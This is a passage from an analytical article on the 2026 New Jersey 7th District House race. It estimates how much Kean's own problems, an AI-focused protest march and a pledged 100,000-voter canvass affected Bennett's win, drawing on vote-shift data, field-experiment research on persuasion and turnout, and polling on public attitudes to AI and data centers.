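It is therefore unclear which side spent more overall. Bennett did raise more money, but that may be partly because donors like to give to candidates who look likely to win.

### Kean's own problems and the statewide swing

Kean's defeat seems less specific to him when compared with other New Jersey results. The table shows the Democratic or Republican lead in several House races and how far each race moved toward the Democrats.

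| Race | 2024 | 2026 | Shift toward Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7th District (Kean) | Republican by 5.4 points | Democrat by 16.7 | 22.1 |
| 1st District | Democrat by 17.8 | Democrat by 41.2 | 23.4 |
| 2nd District | Republican by 16.9 | Democrat by 3.3 | 20.2 |
| 9th District | Democrat by 4.9 | Democrat by 35.6 | 30.7 |
| All New Jersey House races | Democrats by 7.1 | Democrats by 28.6 | 21.5 |

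The statewide figure slightly overstates the shift, because Republicans had no candidate in the 8th District in 2026. Even so, Kean's district moved about as much as the state did. Rep. Jeff Van Drew, the Republican in the 2nd District, lost a much safer seat than Kean's, though he had not been absent from Congress for four months as Kean had. Only one New Jersey Republican will be left in the House (CBS News, *Blue wave leaves just 1 New Jersey Republican in the House*, 2026).

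The swing reached local offices too. *Is western New Jersey turning purple?* (Seewald, 2026) reports that Morris County, which is partly in Kean's district, elected its first Democratic county commissioner in 53 years. Hunterdon County, which is entirely in the district, voted Democratic for both the House and the Senate.

Comparing Kean with the Republican candidates for Senate roughly separates his own problems from his party's. In 2024 the Republican Senate candidate carried NJ-7 by about 2 points, and Kean's margin was about 3 points better. In 2026 Justin Murphy, a former deputy mayor of a small township, was the Republican candidate and lost the district to Sen. Cory Booker by about 15 points. Kean did nearly 2 points worse than Murphy.

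Kean thus lost about 5 points relative to other Republicans, or roughly 17,000 votes of the margin. This is a crude estimate of the combined effect of everything particular to his race, including the absence, the trades, Bennett's campaign and anything the marchers achieved. Without these factors, Bennett would still have won by nearly 40,000 votes. The estimate could be off by several points because the Senate candidates had their own strengths and weaknesses, but only a much larger error would change the conclusion.

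Polls also show little sign of change around the time of the march. Bennett led 47% to 43% in a late May poll and 47% to 42% in a mid-September one. Different firms conducted them, and each poll had a margin of error of 4.7 points, so they could easily have missed a small effect.

### The promise to reach 100,000 voters

The organizers do not appear to have published a count of the voters they reached, and no script or leaflet from the canvass has been found. In their August pledge, they only outlined their message and did not specify how many of the contacts would be at the door, by phone or by text.

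Whether 100,000 was a realistic number depends heavily on the method. If a volunteer can knock on 20 doors an hour, 100,000 doors take 5,000 hours, or 1,250 four-hour shifts. The groups would have needed about 15 volunteers out every day from the march to the election. Three organizations with paid staff and members across the state could have managed that, but it would have been a large effort. A few volunteers could send 100,000 text messages in much less time.

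Make the Road Action, one of the organizers, had endorsed Brian Varela over Bennett in the Democratic primary. Bennett won with 45% of the vote, and Varela finished third with 19%. The pledge was also about Kean, so the groups could campaign against him without praising Bennett.

### What research says about persuasion

Kalla and Broockman, who ran the experiment on donors and meetings with members of Congress, also studied whether campaigns change people's votes. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), they combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine of their own. In these experiments, a campaign contacts a randomly chosen group of voters and leaves a similar group alone. Researchers then compare how the two groups vote or say they will vote.

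Their best estimate of the average effect on which candidate people chose in a general election was zero. Some people may still change their minds on a doorstep, but by the autumn most voters know which party they prefer, and they rarely learn anything from one more conversation that outweighs that preference.

Kalla and Broockman found two exceptions. Campaigns sometimes persuaded people when a candidate had taken an unusually unpopular position and the campaign had worked hard to find the voters who would care about it. Researchers could also detect an effect from contact long before an election if they measured it right away, but the effect faded.

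The Summit groups might have hoped to fit the first exception. Kean's vote to block state AI laws for ten years was probably unpopular, and canvassers could have looked for Republicans who worried about data centers, but there is no sign that they did. The second exception is less promising, because anyone the groups persuaded in August had nearly three months to return to their earlier views.

### What canvassing does for turnout

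Canvassing is better at getting people to vote than at changing whom they vote for. In *The Effects of Canvassing, Telephone Calls, and Direct Mail on Voter Turnout* (2000), Gerber and Green described a turnout experiment with about 30,000 registered voters in New Haven, Connecticut, before the 1998 midterm. They found that a nonpartisan conversation at the door raised turnout by about nine percentage points among the people canvassers reached. Mail had a small effect and phone calls had none.

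Later experiments mostly found smaller effects from canvassing. Canvassers also fail to reach most of the people on their lists, because nobody is home or answers the door.

A rough calculation shows how many votes the Summit canvass could have produced. Suppose that:

1. Volunteers try 100,000 voters at their doors.
2. A quarter of them answer and talk, which makes 25,000 conversations.
3. Each conversation raises the chance of voting by four percentage points, which produces 1,000 extra voters.
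4. Three-quarters of the extra voters choose Bennett and a quarter choose Kean, so Bennett gains 750 votes and Kean gains 250.

Bennett's lead then grows by 500 votes, or 0.9% of her actual margin. The table compares this with a text campaign, whose effect is assumed, and with a best case in which volunteers talk to all 100,000 voters and are as effective as the canvassers in New Haven. All three cases use the same three-to-one split between the candidates.

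| Case | Voters reached | Rise in turnout | Extra voters | Gain in Bennett's lead | Share of her margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text messages | 100,000 | 0.3 points | 300 | 150 | 0.3% |
| Door knocking, a quarter answer | 25,000 | 4 points | 1,000 | 500 | 0.9% |
| Best case | 100,000 | 9 points | 9,000 | 4,500 | 8% |

If every extra voter in the best case had chosen Bennett, the canvass would still have supplied only 16% of her margin.

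Each voter who switches candidates changes the margin by two votes, so Kean would have needed about 28,200 of Bennett's voters to choose him instead. A canvass could therefore have decided the election only by persuading more than a quarter of the 100,000 people on its list, but the average effect in the experiments was about zero.

The pledge was a reasonable plan for a district that Kean had won by about 8,700 votes in the previous midterm. A few hundred votes can decide a close election, and the organizers could not have known in August that this one would not be close.

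The groups could have measured their effect on turnout quite cheaply, because New Jersey's voter file records who voted, though not for whom. They could have left a random part of their list uncontacted and compared its turnout with that of the people they contacted.

### Did voters care about AI?

Most Americans are uneasy about AI. In an AP-NORC poll published on October 8, 2026, in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, and 8% said too slowly. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, 2026) compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in each. It also cited a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

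None of these results shows that people based their votes on the issue. Someone can tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast and then choose a candidate because of grocery prices, abortion or Trump. The Quinnipiac question was also about a different worry from those of the Summit marchers, who talked about electric bills, deportations and donors.

The Fairleigh Dickinson University poll on data centers, the closest evidence from New Jersey, also measured opinion, not how much the issue affected people's votes. An exit poll of NJ-7 voters on their most important issue would be better evidence, but none has been found.

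AI might have affected the election indirectly, through the cost of living. Bennett ran mainly on affordability, including the prices of gas, groceries, healthcare and childcare, according to Hayes and Yi. Data centers had pushed up household electric bills, so voters angry about those bills were partly reacting to data centers, even if they didn't know it. But electricity was only one of many rising costs, so it would be a stretch to say that everyone who voted on prices was voting on AI.

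Most high school students are also too young to vote, so many of the marchers could affect the result only through other people.

### Vartan's claim about both parties

Greg Vartan, the Summit Democratic leader, argued at the rally that data centers should unite voters of every political leaning. The AP-NORC poll and the data center bans in towns run by both parties support this fairly well as a description of public opinion.

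It holds up less well as a prediction about voting. If opposition to data centers had brought many Republicans over to Bennett in particular, she should have done much better in the district than Booker. Her lead was less than 2 points larger than his, and Kean's absence and trades could easily account for that. The issue might have helped both Democrats equally, but then its effect would be impossible to distinguish from the general swing.

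An issue that unites voters can be hard to use in an election, because it changes votes only if the candidates differ on it and voters know that they do. New Jersey's best-known Democrat, Gov. Mikie Sherrill, was resisting a statewide pause on data centers, and Bennett is not known to have called for one. A Republican in Sussex County who wanted to stop a data center had no obvious reason to think Bennett would do more than Kean would.

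### Where AI appeared in Bennett's campaign

Bennett used parts of the marchers' case, but she seems to have rarely tied them to AI. The clearest exception was her charge that Kean had supported tax breaks for data centers. Her attacks on his stock trades sometimes involved the same companies the marchers complained about. But she could criticize the trades just as well on ethical grounds, and her first general election ad, in early September, was about ethics and her time in the Navy.

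She treated donations similarly. Her criticism of Kean's corporate PAC money applied to donations from every industry, including those from Google and Amazon. It did not apply to Thiel's personal donation, and raising that donation would have invited questions about her own donors.

This was probably sensible, because voters who disliked corporate money or stock trading in Congress could agree with her without having an opinion on AI.

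### What Bennett has promised

Bennett takes office in January 2027 with few known commitments on AI. As far as is known, she has neither said whether she would vote to override state AI laws nor released a detailed plan for data centers.

She repeatedly called for reversing the tax cuts for corporations and the wealthy in Trump's 2025 law. That could include the equipment deduction behind her accusation about data centers, though she might prefer to narrow or keep it because it also helps many other businesses.

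Her supporters may want different policies on data centers. The New Jersey chapter of the Sierra Club, an environmental group, endorsed her, as did iron workers' and pipe fitters' unions, whose members could get work building the centers.

Her firmest promises were about money in politics. She campaigned aggressively on overturning *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission*, the 2010 Supreme Court decision that allows companies and other outside groups to spend unlimited sums on elections. End Citizens United, a group that campaigns against the ruling, endorsed her. A new House member can do little about the ruling alone, because either the Court would have to overrule it or two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states would have to approve a constitutional amendment.

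Success would affect super PACs such as Leading the Future more than direct gifts like the Thiel donation that the marchers wanted Kean to return. Such gifts were legal long before *Citizens United*.

On immigration, Bennett also disagrees with some of the movement behind the march. Hayes and Yi reported that she wants to reform ICE and rejected progressives' calls to abolish it. A reformed ICE would still need case-management software, and Bennett has no known position on whether Palantir should supply it.
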